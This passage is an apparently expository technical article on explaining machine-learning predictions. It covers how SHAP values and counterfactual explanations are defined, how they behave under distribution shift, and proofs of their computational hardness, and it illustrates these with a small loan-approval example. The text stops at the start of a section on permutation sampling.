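# The limits of SHAP and counterfactual explanations: cost, distribution shift and reliance on generative models

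## What SHAP values and counterfactual explanations compute

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and counterfactual explanations both explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. SHAP divides the prediction among the input features, such as an applicant's income and savings. A counterfactual explanation presents a similar input that would have received a different prediction, such as the same loan applicant with a higher income. People use both on models too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees. Part of the demand for such explanations comes from law. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, mention the notices that US lenders must give applicants under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

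Exact SHAP values can take an impractical amount of computation. Both SHAP and counterfactual explanations can go wrong when the data or the model changes, and some versions depend on a second model that has learned what realistic inputs look like. Most of these problems come from how the two methods are defined.

### Dividing a prediction among features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP by way of a larger family, which they named additive feature attribution methods. A method in this family explains a model $f$ at one input by means of a much simpler function $g$, which has one on-off switch per feature:

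$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, and $z'_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent. $\phi_i$ is the share assigned to feature $i$, and $\phi_0$ is the value when every feature is absent. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods had this form. The form alone does not determine the shares, because many sets of numbers add up to the same total.

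For that they turned to cooperative game theory. Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work on a given day. A group of employees is a coalition $S$, and the value function $v(S)$ gives the profit that the coalition makes. The Shapley value of employee $i$ is a weighted average of how much the profit rises when $i$ joins:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

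*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) explains the weights by having the players join one at a time in a random order. Each player is credited with the change in value when it joins. The fraction in the formula is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$, so the Shapley value is a player's average contribution over all possible orders.

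### What it means for a feature to be absent

Most models need a value for every feature before they return anything, so a feature can't be left out the way an employee can stay at home. As Chen and colleagues put it, a machine-learning model is not a coalitional game by default, and someone has to turn it into one.

Lundberg and Lee "remove" a feature by averaging over the values it might have had. For a coalition $S$ of known features, they keep the applicant's actual values, fill in the other features from data called the background distribution, run the model on each completed input, and take the mean output.

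We can work through the whole calculation for a small loan model with two features, a steady job ($x_1$) and sufficient savings ($x_2$), each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model returns $x_1 \cdot x_2$, so it approves a loan (output 1) only when the applicant has both. In the background distribution, the two features are independent and each is 1 with probability 0.5. Our example applicant has both, written (1,1).

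| Known features | Inputs to average over | Value of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 0.25 |
| job | (1,0), (1,1) | 0.5 |
| savings | (0,1), (1,1) | 0.5 |
| both | (1,1) | 1 |

The features can join in two orders. If the job joins first, it raises the value from 0.25 to 0.5, a contribution of 0.25, and savings then contribute the remaining 0.5. If savings join first, the job contributes 0.5. The job's average contribution is 0.375, and by symmetry so is that of savings. The two averages sum to 0.75, the prediction of 1 minus the average output of 0.25. Two features form only four coalitions, but every further feature doubles the number, so exact SHAP values can take a lot of computation.

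### Three properties and one solution

Lundberg and Lee chose the Shapley formula because of a uniqueness result. They ask three things of an additive attribution:

- Local accuracy: the starting value and the shares add up to the model's prediction. In the loan example, 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.
- Missingness: a feature that is missing from the original input gets a share of zero. This is mostly bookkeeping, which Lundberg and Lee needed in order to carry the game-theory proofs over to their family of methods. An applicant without savings does not have a "missing" feature in this sense, since the model knows the value and the value is 0.
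- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, its share must not fall.

To illustrate consistency, suppose the bank adds 0.2 to the score of anyone with a steady job. Knowing about the job now adds 0.1 more than before to every coalition (0.2 minus the 0.1 that the average applicant gains), so the job's share rises from 0.375 to 0.475. The share of savings stays the same.

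Shapley values are the only shares that have all three properties. Lundberg and Lee proved this using a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young. They concluded that any additive method that assigns different shares violates local accuracy or consistency.

The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because it starts from a value function that someone has already chosen. Sundararajan and Najmi list several ways of applying the Shapley value to the same prediction, with very different results, and argue that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That seems too strong if taken literally, since the theorem does rule out other formulas once the value function is fixed, but the loan example illustrates their concern. Instead of averaging, one could fill in absent features from a single reference applicant, called a baseline. For the same model and applicant, the baseline (0,0)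 gives job and savings 0.5 each, while the baseline (1,0) gives job 0 and savings 1, because the applicant and the baseline both have a job.

Chen and colleagues give an example showing that a feature's attribution can depend on how the feature is coded. Their linear model uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of all zeros. A male applicant's gender gets an attribution of 0 when male is coded as 0 and −10 when male is coded as 1, though the two models are equivalent.

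Averaging over many baselines removes the arbitrary choice of a single one, but the analyst must then choose a background distribution to draw them from. In the loan example, the job's share is 0.5, 0, 1 and 0 under the four possible baselines, and the mean is again 0.375. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats the background distribution as part of the definition of the quantity being estimated, so two analysts who use different background distributions are computing different quantities, even if neither makes an error.

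SHAP also requires a choice of how to draw the unknown features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with a conditional value function, which draws them from their distribution given the known features. That distribution is hard to estimate, so for computation they suggest drawing the unknown features independently of the known ones. This gives the marginal, or interventional, value function, which *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes as the most common. The two functions agree in the loan example because job and savings are independent there. Features in real data are rarely independent, and researchers disagree about which function to use.

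### The nearest input with the desired output

Counterfactual explanations consider only complete inputs, so they avoid the problem of absent features. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed them for people affected by automated decisions. In its leading example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

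To find such an input, they reuse the machinery of training. Training looks for the model weights that best fit the data. A counterfactual search holds the weights fixed and looks for an input $x'$ that is close to the original $x$ and whose output is close to a target $y'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

The squared term penalises outputs far from the target, and the distance $d$ penalises large changes to the input. The procedure is to solve for $x'$, increase $\lambda$, and repeat until the output is close enough to the target. Because the search can get stuck in a poor local solution, Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

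Consider a loan applicant with a job but no savings, (1,0), whom the model refuses. The target is 1, and $d$ counts changed features. At (1,0) the objective equals $\lambda$, since the output misses the target by 1. At (1,1) it equals 1, since one feature has changed and the output meets the target. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 1, the minimum is at (1,1), and the explanation is that with sufficient savings, the applicant would have got the loan. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, restate the objective in these terms, as the smallest $d(x,x')$ for which $f(x') = y'$. They call a counterfactual valid if the model gives it the desired output, and they review requirements that later authors have added, such as that the person be able to make the change.

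Which counterfactual is "nearest" depends a great deal on the distance function. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. They first used a plain squared distance and restricted race to its two recorded values. The search proposed a grade-point average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. Grades vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so a plain squared distance treats even a large change in grades as small.

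Their preferred distance divides each feature's absolute change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely the feature varies in the data, and adds up the results. Minimizing a sum of absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanations shorter. Under this distance, the counterfactuals for all five students changed the exam score and not the grades (from 18.3 to 34.9 for the student who had needed the 8.4). The counterfactuals for the two Black students also changed their race to white, which showed that the network depended on race.

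### Why the two methods can point in different directions

SHAP values and counterfactuals help answer different questions. Verma and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose bank refuses her a mortgage. A feature attribution, such as a set of SHAP values, could help her understand why the bank refused, and a counterfactual could show her what to change before applying again.

In the loan example, SHAP and the counterfactual happen to agree for the applicant (1,0), since both pick out savings. The SHAP values are +0.125 for the job and −0.375 for savings, which add up to −0.25, the gap between this applicant's score of 0 and the average of 0.25. For an applicant with neither a job nor savings, the SHAP values are −0.125 each. Someone reading these values as advice would conclude that the lack of savings matters only a third as much as it did for (1,0). Yet this applicant is further from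 a loan, because getting savings alone would change nothing and the nearest counterfactual, (1,1), is two changes away.

Counterfactuals can also mislead. The one for (1,0) leaves the job unchanged, so a careless reader could conclude that the job played no part, even though no amount of savings would have helped without it. Wachter and colleagues warn about this in the context of discrimination. If a counterfactual changes someone's race, the decision about that person depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show whether the decision depended on race, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

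### When the data or the model changes

A counterfactual is partly a prediction about a future application, and Verma and colleagues note that it holds only if the model does not change before the applicant returns. That is a strong assumption in lending. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, define dataset shift (or distribution shift) as a difference between the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and outcomes $y$ in training and in use. Two kinds of shift matter for loans.

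Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, while the relation between input and outcome, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then used on cartoons. Qian and colleagues give the example of a rise in wages across the economy, which gradually makes a credit rule based on income less reliable.

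In concept shift, the relation between features and outcome, $P(y \mid x)$, changes while $P(x)$ stays the same. A higher interest rate can cause it, since the same borrower may become a worse risk when the loan costs more.

Lenders usually respond by monitoring the model's performance, retraining it on newer data when it degrades, and deploying the new version. Qian and colleagues point out that this works only with a delay, because a bank has to wait to see who repays. The new training data also leave out the applicants the bank refused, because it never learns how they would have behaved.

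These changes affect the two kinds of explanation differently. In the loan example, suppose a covariate shift reduces the proportion of applicants with savings from 0.5 to 0.2, and the analyst refreshes the background data. The SHAP values of the applicant (1,1) go from 0.375 each to 0.3 for the job and 0.6 for savings, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. The counterfactual for (1,0) is still (1,1). If a concept shift occurs instead, and people with both a job and savings start to default, neither explanation changes. Both still describe the model correctly, but the model is now wrong about those borrowers. If the bank updates the model to also require a clean repayment record, an applicant who followed the old counterfactual and saved up may be refused again.

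### Models that learn what realistic inputs look like

The 8.4 grade-point average shows that an input can be mathematically close to a real person without describing anyone who could exist. Wachter and colleagues saw the same danger in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, and often invisibly, so that a model misclassifies them. Adversarial images appear to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the original input.

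The data manifold is the region where realistic data lie. Nobody can write down its boundaries for faces or loan applicants, but a generative model can learn to approximate it from examples and then produce new examples. Work on explanations often uses three types of generative model.

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which has an encoder that turns an input into a distribution over short numerical codes and a decoder that turns a code back into an input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the codes close to a simple fixed distribution, typically a bell curve. Drawing a code from that fixed distribution and decoding it produces a new example.

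A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks to compete with each other. In the design from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), a generator turns random noise into examples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an example came from the real data. The paper compares them to counterfeiters and police, who force each other to improve, ideally until nobody can tell the fakes from the real thing.

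Training a diffusion model involves adding random noise to real examples step by step until only noise remains, and teaching a network to reverse the steps (*Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting*, 2026). The network can then start from pure noise and work back to a new example. This is slow because it takes many steps. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) reports that the earlier model in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) needed hundreds of passes through the network to produce a good sample, and reduces this to as few as 50.

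### Two problems under one name

"Distribution shift" can refer to two problems in this field, and it is easy to run them together.

The explanation method can itself cause distribution shift. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) notes that sampling absent features from their marginal distribution breaks the dependencies between features and can produce implausible inputs. Suppose that every applicant with a steady job also has savings, and that nobody else does. If we write each applicant as (job, savings), the training data contain only (0,0) and (1,1). To value the coalition in which only the job is known, marginal SHAP still runs the model on (1,0) and includes the output in the explanation, although the model was never trained on such an applicant. This can happen as soon as the model is deployed, before the population has changed. Counterfactual search has the same weakness whenever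 it leaves the data manifold.

The other problem is that the world changes after training. The inputs are real, but the model learned from a different population (covariate shift) or from borrowers who behaved differently (concept shift).

Unrealistic inputs and changes in the data over time may need separate remedies. A generative model trained on last year's loan applicants will fill in absent features with values that were realistic last year but may not be now. A bank that retrains its loan model every month can still have an explainer that tests the model on combinations of features that no real applicant has.

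## Proofs about the cost of exact explanations

The SHAP value formula uses every coalition of features, and $M$ features form $2^M$ coalitions. Thirty features form about 1.07 billion coalitions, and each needs an average of the model's output over the background data. If the background data contain 100 applicants, this takes about 107 billion runs of the model, or about 30 hours at a million runs per second. With 40 features, the same calculation would take about three and a half years.

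Following the formula literally takes this much computation, but some models allow a shortcut. In a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between its actual and average values. That is why the bank's extra 0.2 for a steady job raised the job's share by 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. A linear model with 30 features needs 30 such multiplications and no coalitions.

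Researchers use complexity theory to find out which models have a shortcut. The theory classifies problems by how fast the computing time grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every yes-or-no problem whose "yes" answers have a proof that a computer can check quickly, and #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any such problem. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard or #P-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

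### From average outputs to SHAP values

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when the features are independent, a model's SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time if and only if its average output can. The theorem holds for any model that makes single predictions in polynomial time and whose features take finitely many values. The conditional and marginal value functions agree when features are independent, so the theorem covers both.

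One direction follows from local accuracy: subtracting the SHAP values from the prediction leaves the average output.

The other direction is harder to prove. The Shapley formula weights a coalition only by its size, so it is enough to know the total value $v_k$ of all coalitions of each size $k$. A model $G$ with $n$ features has $2^n$ coalitions but only $n+1$ of these totals.

To get at the totals, imagine choosing a coalition at random. Each feature independently becomes known with probability $z/(1+z)$, for some positive number $z$, and otherwise takes a random value from the background distribution. A particular coalition of size $k$ then comes up with probability $z^k/(1+z)^n$. But this procedure is also just another way of drawing independent features. If a feature's actual value is 1, and it equals 1 with probability $p$ in the background distribution, it now equals 1 with probability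 $(p+z)/(1+z)$. Writing $E_z[G]$ for the average output under these altered probabilities, we get

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} z^k v_k = (1+z)^n\, E_z[G]$$

Van den Broeck and colleagues derive this identity by direct algebra. In the loan example, the totals are 0.25 for the empty coalition, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the coalitions of one feature, and 1 for the coalition of both features, so the left side is $0.25 + z + z^2$. On the right, each feature equals 1 with probability $(0.5+z)/(1+z)$, and the average output is the square of this probability. Multiplying that square by $(1+z)^2$ gives $(0.5+z)^2$, which also equals $0.25 + z + z^2$.

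Each choice of $z$ gives one linear equation in the $n+1$ unknown totals. With $n+1$ different choices, the equations form a Vandermonde system, which has exactly one solution. For the loan model, setting $z$ to 1, 2 and 3 gives right-hand sides of 2.25, 6.25 and 12.25, so the totals are 0.25, 1 and 1.

Finding one feature's SHAP value takes two runs of the procedure on the remaining features, one with that feature fixed at 1 and one with it fixed at 0. With the job fixed at 1, the loan model depends only on savings, and the totals are 0.5 and 1. With the job fixed at 0, the model always refuses, and both totals are 0. Multiplying the differences by 0.5, the chance that a random applicant has no job, gives 0.25 and 0.5. These are the job's contributions when it is added first and second, and their mean is 0.375, as before.

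With 30 features, this takes 60 averages per feature, or 1,800 in total, plus some linear algebra. That is much less work than going through a billion coalitions if each average is easy to compute, but an average over all possible inputs can itself involve a billion terms.

### Models with a shortcut and models without one

The average output of a decision tree is easy to compute. Each input reaches exactly one leaf, so the average is found by multiplying each leaf's value by the probability of reaching it and adding the results. With independent features, that probability is a product of simple terms. For example, a tree for the loan model that tests the job and then savings approves in only one leaf, which applicants reach with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same method works for random forests and boosted trees that add or average their trees' outputs, because the average of a sum of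 trees is the sum of their averages. Van den Broeck and colleagues list all of these, along with linear regression, as polynomial-time cases.

Logistic regression is missing from that list, although it is one of the simplest models in use. It computes a weighted sum of the features and turns it into a probability with an S-shaped function. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that its average output is #P-hard to compute, even when every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their theorem implies that its SHAP values are also #P-hard to compute.

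The proof encodes a counting problem in a logistic regression. The problem is to count the selections from a list of whole numbers that add up to exactly half of the list's total. For 1, 2 and 3 there are two, {1, 2} and {3}. The regression has one on-off feature per number, with very large weights proportional to the numbers. Its intercept is set so that the output is almost 1 if the selected numbers add up to more than half of the total, and almost 0 otherwise. Three of the eight possible selections exceed half, so the average output is about 3/8. If no selection came to exactly half, the average would be about 1/2, because whenever a selection exceeds half, the numbers left out add up to less than half. The shortfall of about 1/8 is half the share of selections that come to exactly half, so there are two of them among the eight. This counting problem is #P-hard for long lists of large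 numbers, so computing the average output is #P-hard too.

Neural networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) activation functions include logistic regression as a special case, so their SHAP values are also #P-hard to compute. The difficulty for logistic regression comes entirely from the sigmoid function. The weighted sum it is applied to is a linear model, so a lender can explain an applicant's score exactly with a few multiplications, even when exact SHAP values for the probability are infeasible to compute.

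Generalized additive models show the same contrast. Such a model adds up separate functions of single features, and practitioners often choose it because they can plot and read each function. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) analyzed these models under the assumption that features are independent. When each feature has a small, fixed set of possible values, SHAP values take polynomial time to compute if the model outputs the sum itself, but are #P-hard to compute if it compares the sum with a threshold and returns yes or no.

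Whether the yes-or-no case is hard depends on the precision of the coefficients. Bassan and colleagues show that the computing time is polynomial if the coefficients are small whole numbers, because it grows with the size of the coefficients and not just with their number of digits. A credit scorecard that awards a few points for each answer has coefficients of this kind.

They also found that when features can take any value in a very large range, or any real number, SHAP values remain easy to compute for sums of splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces) but become #P-hard for sums of neural networks or boosted trees. This is compatible with the positive result for tree ensembles above because problem size is measured differently in the two results. Van den Broeck and colleagues assume a list of the probability of every possible value, which for a feature stored in 32 bits has over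 four billion entries.

### When features depend on each other

When features are not independent, conditional SHAP values are hard to compute even for trivial models. Van den Broeck and colleagues first considered a naive Bayes distribution, in which all other features depend on a single feature and are otherwise independent of one another. For example, having a job might make savings, a lease and a clean repayment record more likely. For a model that returns only the central feature, here the job, deciding whether that feature's SHAP value exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard.

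This is because the known features in a coalition without the job still carry information about it. Valuing such a coalition requires the probability of the job given those features, which by Bayes' rule is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum. The same number puzzle can be encoded in that function. Using a simpler model doesn't avoid the problem, because the difficulty now lies in the data distribution.

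Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing SHAP values is also #P-hard when the data distribution is a plain table of past applicants with each row equally likely, which they call the empirical distribution. This holds even for models that use only one feature. For each coalition, conditional SHAP keeps the rows that match the applicant on the known features and averages the model's output over them. A single average takes one pass through the table, but different coalitions can keep different rows, and they showed that adding up over all coalitions is equivalent to a known hard counting problem about logical formulas. So the equivalence between computing SHAP values and computing average outputs no longer holds once features are dependent.

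### Is TreeSHAP exact?

These results are relevant to TreeSHAP, an algorithm for decision trees and tree ensembles that Lundberg and other colleagues published after the original SHAP paper. They claimed it computes exact SHAP values in polynomial time. GitHub users pointed out that it does not compute the conditional values in SHAP's definition, and Van den Broeck and colleagues confirmed this with a counterexample.

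The counterexample uses six data points, which we can read as applicants: two have neither a job nor savings, one has only savings, one has only a job, and two have both. The tree splits first on job and then on savings. Suppose we know only that an applicant has no savings. Two of the three applicants without savings also have no job, so the conditional average should give weight 2/3 to "no job" and 1/3 to "job". The recursion in the 2018 version of TreeSHAP gives each a weight of 1/2, because it weights the two job branches by their shares of all applicants and doesn't account for what the lack of savings implies about the job.

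The recursion does not compute the marginal value function either. The table shows the value of each coalition for an applicant with both a job and savings, under the same loan model as before, which approves only applicants who have both.

| Known features | Conditional | Marginal | 2018 recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| job | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| savings | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
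| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both proper value functions give job and savings SHAP values of 0.33 each. The recursion gives 0.42 to job and 0.25 to savings, although the two features are interchangeable in the model and the data. The values differ only because the tree splits on job first.

The theorem on empirical distributions rules out a polynomial-time repair of TreeSHAP for conditional values, unless #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time. Marginal values are easier to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) describes TreeSHAP as an algorithm for marginal values and classifies that task as solvable in polynomial time for trees and a table of background data. The marginal function draws the absent features from the same rows for every coalition, so the SHAP value is an average of simpler SHAP values, each computed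 with one row as the baseline. Each of these is easy to compute for trees.

Whether "exact" is accurate depends on the value function and the implementation. It is accurate for a version that fills in absent features from background rows, provided the results are described as marginal values. It is wrong as a claim about conditional values. The 2018 recursion matches neither the marginal nor the conditional definition.

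### How much the value function matters

Earlier complexity results had mostly concerned conditional SHAP, so Marzouk and colleagues systematically compared the value functions used in conditional, marginal and single-baseline SHAP for several types of model and data distribution.

The gap between SHAP variants was largest for decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles that output a number. For these, marginal and baseline SHAP take polynomial time even if a hidden Markov model generates the data. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes from one feature to the next and influences the value of each, so the features can depend on one another. Such models can also represent independent features and plain data tables. For the same three model types, conditional SHAP is already NP-hard on a plain table, so an analyst who switches from the marginal to the conditional function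 may make an easy problem intractable without changing the model.

For other models, SHAP values are hard to compute even with the simplest choice, a single baseline. For a tree ensemble that classifies by majority vote, the problem is NP-hard. The proof reduces from a standard NP-hard problem, deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all $m$ conditions of a logical formula. Each condition becomes a tree that votes yes when the condition holds, and $m-1$ added trees always vote no, so a majority of the $2m-1$ trees vote yes only if all $m$ conditions hold. With a baseline of all zeros and an applicant of all ones, each coalition corresponds to one assignment. A tree can vote yes only if one extra feature takes the applicant's value, and that feature has a positive SHAP value exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

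Random forests therefore have a shortcut under the marginal function if they average their trees' outputs, but not in general if they count their trees' votes. Marzouk and colleagues also proved that baseline SHAP is hard to compute for sigmoid networks and for recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. For sigmoid networks, they used the voting-theory problem of deciding whether a voter with a given weight can ever change the outcome.

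### Approximate values and rankings

If exact SHAP values are too hard to compute, one could approximate them or only determine which of two features matters more. In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) studied both options for models that are logical rules over yes-or-no features.

Researchers began with exact values. SHAP takes polynomial time if the rules form a circuit in which the inputs to an "or" can never be true together and the inputs to an "and" share no features. Decision trees are one example. Probabilities then add at every "or" and multiply at every "and". If either property is missing, the problem is #P-hard in general, because SHAP values can be used to count the inputs the model accepts. With $M$ binary features and all inputs equally likely, that count is $2^M$ times the difference between the prediction and the sum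 of the SHAP values. For the loan model, it is 4 × (1 − 0.75) = 1.

Their results on approximation concern rule lists that accept anyone who meets at least one rule, such as "job and savings" or "lease and no debts". For these lists, a fast randomized algorithm can estimate the number of accepted inputs to within a small percentage. Arenas and colleagues proved that no such algorithm exists for SHAP values, unless NP = RP. (That would mean that randomized algorithms could quickly solve every problem in NP, which few researchers believe.)

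For example, suppose a bank approves loans using a list of rules, then adds a rule that approves anyone with a guarantor. For an applicant with a guarantor, the guarantor's SHAP value is zero if the old list already approved everybody, and positive otherwise. An estimate within, say, 50 percent of the true value is also zero in the first case and positive in the second. Anyone who could compute such an estimate could therefore tell whether the old list approved everybody, which is hard to determine for long lists of rules.

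This argument works only if rules can include negative conditions, such as "no debts". Otherwise an applicant with none of the listed features is always refused, and the question is trivial. Arenas and colleagues gave a longer proof that the result still holds when every rule has at most two conditions, all positive, such as "job and savings". They also proved that, again unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell which of two features has the higher SHAP value, even when every rule has at most three conditions, all positive. Ranking features therefore doesn't avoid the problem in the worst case.

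These theorems concern relative error, but a user may care more about absolute error. The proofs rely on SHAP values that are zero or extremely small. For marginal SHAP, an analyst can estimate a feature's value by averaging its contributions over randomly drawn feature orders and background rows. If the model outputs 0 or 1, each contribution lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of random draws, about 74,000 draws per feature put the estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 95 percent probability, regardless of the number of features. This estimate is too imprecise to rank two features whose values differ by 0.001, but few people would want to base a decision on such a small difference.

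### Finding the nearest counterfactual

The number of altered inputs in a counterfactual search also grows exponentially with the number of features, and 30 yes-or-no features allow over a billion. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known complexity results and adds new ones. The basic question is whether some change of size at most $k$ gives the desired prediction.

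The proofs also cover semifactual explanations, which describe changes that would not have altered the outcome. The bank could tell the refused applicant (1,0) that it would have refused the loan even if they had no job. Researchers formalize this idea in two ways. The first is to find the smallest set of feature values that guarantees the outcome whatever the other values are, which here is the lack of savings. The second is to find the largest change that leaves the outcome the same, which here is the change to (0,1), where both features differ.

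| Model | Nearest counterfactual | Smallest sufficient set | Largest change with same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (threshold on a weighted sum) | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-complete | not listed |
| Free binary decision diagram | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| ReLU neural network | NP-complete | harder than NP | NP-complete |
| k-nearest neighbours, yes-or-no features | NP-complete | NP-hard | not listed |
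| Ensemble of trees | NP-hard | hard (random forests) | not listed |

A free binary decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may merge again. ReLU is a common activation function in neural networks. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems that are in NP, and "harder than NP" means complete for a class that researchers believe to be strictly larger than NP. For a neural network, even checking that a proposed set of features is sufficient requires searching over all values of the other features. Artelt and colleagues list a polynomial-time result for decision trees, but it applies to sufficient sets from which no single feature can be dropped, and such a set need not be the smallest. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even for decision trees.

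Simple algorithms can find the smallest counterfactual change for some models. In a decision tree, one can go through the leaves that give the desired answer, work out the smallest change that leads to each, and pick the smallest overall. For a perceptron with yes-or-no features, where changes to all features count equally, one flips the features that help most until the sum crosses the threshold. In an ensemble of trees, the answer depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of trees, so going through them all soon becomes impractical.

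Neither SHAP values nor counterfactuals are always easier to compute. Logistic regression with a cut-off is a perceptron, so its nearest counterfactual is easy to find, but computing exact SHAP values for its probability is #P-hard. For a boosted ensemble of trees that outputs a score, computing marginal SHAP values takes polynomial time, but finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-hard.

Bassan and colleagues found that, for generalized additive models, the smallest set of features whose change can alter the decision is easy to find when every feature has a small, fixed set of values. When features have larger or continuous ranges, the problem remains easy for sums of splines but becomes NP-complete for sums of neural networks or boosted trees.

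The difficulty of finding a counterfactual can depend as much on the distance function as on the model. k-nearest-neighbour classifiers predict from the most similar training examples. When their features are continuous, deciding whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance takes polynomial time under straight-line distance but is NP-complete under the sum of absolute changes. Wachter and colleagues preferred a weighted form of that sum.

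Requiring counterfactuals to be realistic can also make them harder to compute. Artelt and colleagues report that finding a counterfactual that passes a plausibility test is NP-complete even for perceptrons and decision diagrams. This is the worst case, where the test is a ReLU network, and a simpler test may require less computation. For ReLU networks, finding a counterfactual that stays valid under a set of possible changes to the model is also NP-hard.

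Their new theorems concern the problem of finding an approximate solution, one whose objective is within some factor of the best. The objective is like that of Wachter and colleagues, with its penalty for missing the target. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, additive tree models and k-nearest-neighbour models, all with yes-or-no inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee such a solution unless P = NP. This holds even if the permitted factor grows exponentially with the size of the model.

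With 30 yes-or-no features, every counterfactual changes between 1 and 30 of them, so any valid counterfactual is at most 30 times as far away as the nearest one. The exponential factor in the theorem must therefore come from cases where it is hard to find any input that reaches the target, not from algorithms proposing very distant counterfactuals. A lender rarely has this problem, because every applicant its model has approved is a valid counterfactual for those it refused, though perhaps a distant one.

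Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Weng and colleagues that does concern distance. For a ReLU network with $n$ neurons, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a distance much smaller than $\ln n$ times the minimum unless P = NP. With 1,000 neurons, that factor is about 7.

### What the proofs leave open about typical models

All of these hardness results are about the worst case. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm is fast on every model in a class as the models grow, but a particular bank's model may still be easy. The logistic regression in the proof has enormous weights that encode a number puzzle, and there is no reason to expect that training on loan data would produce one like it. Exact computation may also be feasible for a small model, even if its class is hard. With 20 features there are about a million coalitions, and the computer from the start of this section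 could evaluate them all against 100 background rows in under two minutes.

The positive results are more directly useful because a polynomial-time algorithm works on every model in its class, including the bank's. But a polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow, and the reduction from SHAP values to averages was designed to prove a theorem rather than to run quickly.

For counterfactuals, Artelt and colleagues point out that almost all complexity results assume yes-or-no or categorical features, and that the problem remains largely open for continuous features, which usually include income and savings. Popular search methods return a counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest, and for many gradient-based methods nobody knows how far it may be from the nearest one. Artelt and colleagues call for more work on average cases and suggest that a reasonably good counterfactual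 is often enough. They add that applications needing the nearest one may have to rule out some types of model.

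## Speed and accuracy tests of approximate SHAP

Programs that compute SHAP values for large models usually sample coalitions. With 30 features, they use a few thousand of about a billion possible coalitions, so the resulting estimate varies somewhat each time it is computed. Since 2017, researchers have tried to reduce the error for the same number of model evaluations. They have also found ways to avoid sampling, either by using the internal structure of one type of model or by training a second model to predict the SHAP values.

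### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling uses a random selection of joining orders instead of all of them. For each order, the analyst records how much each feature changes the coalition's value when it joins, and then averages each feature's changes across the selected orders.

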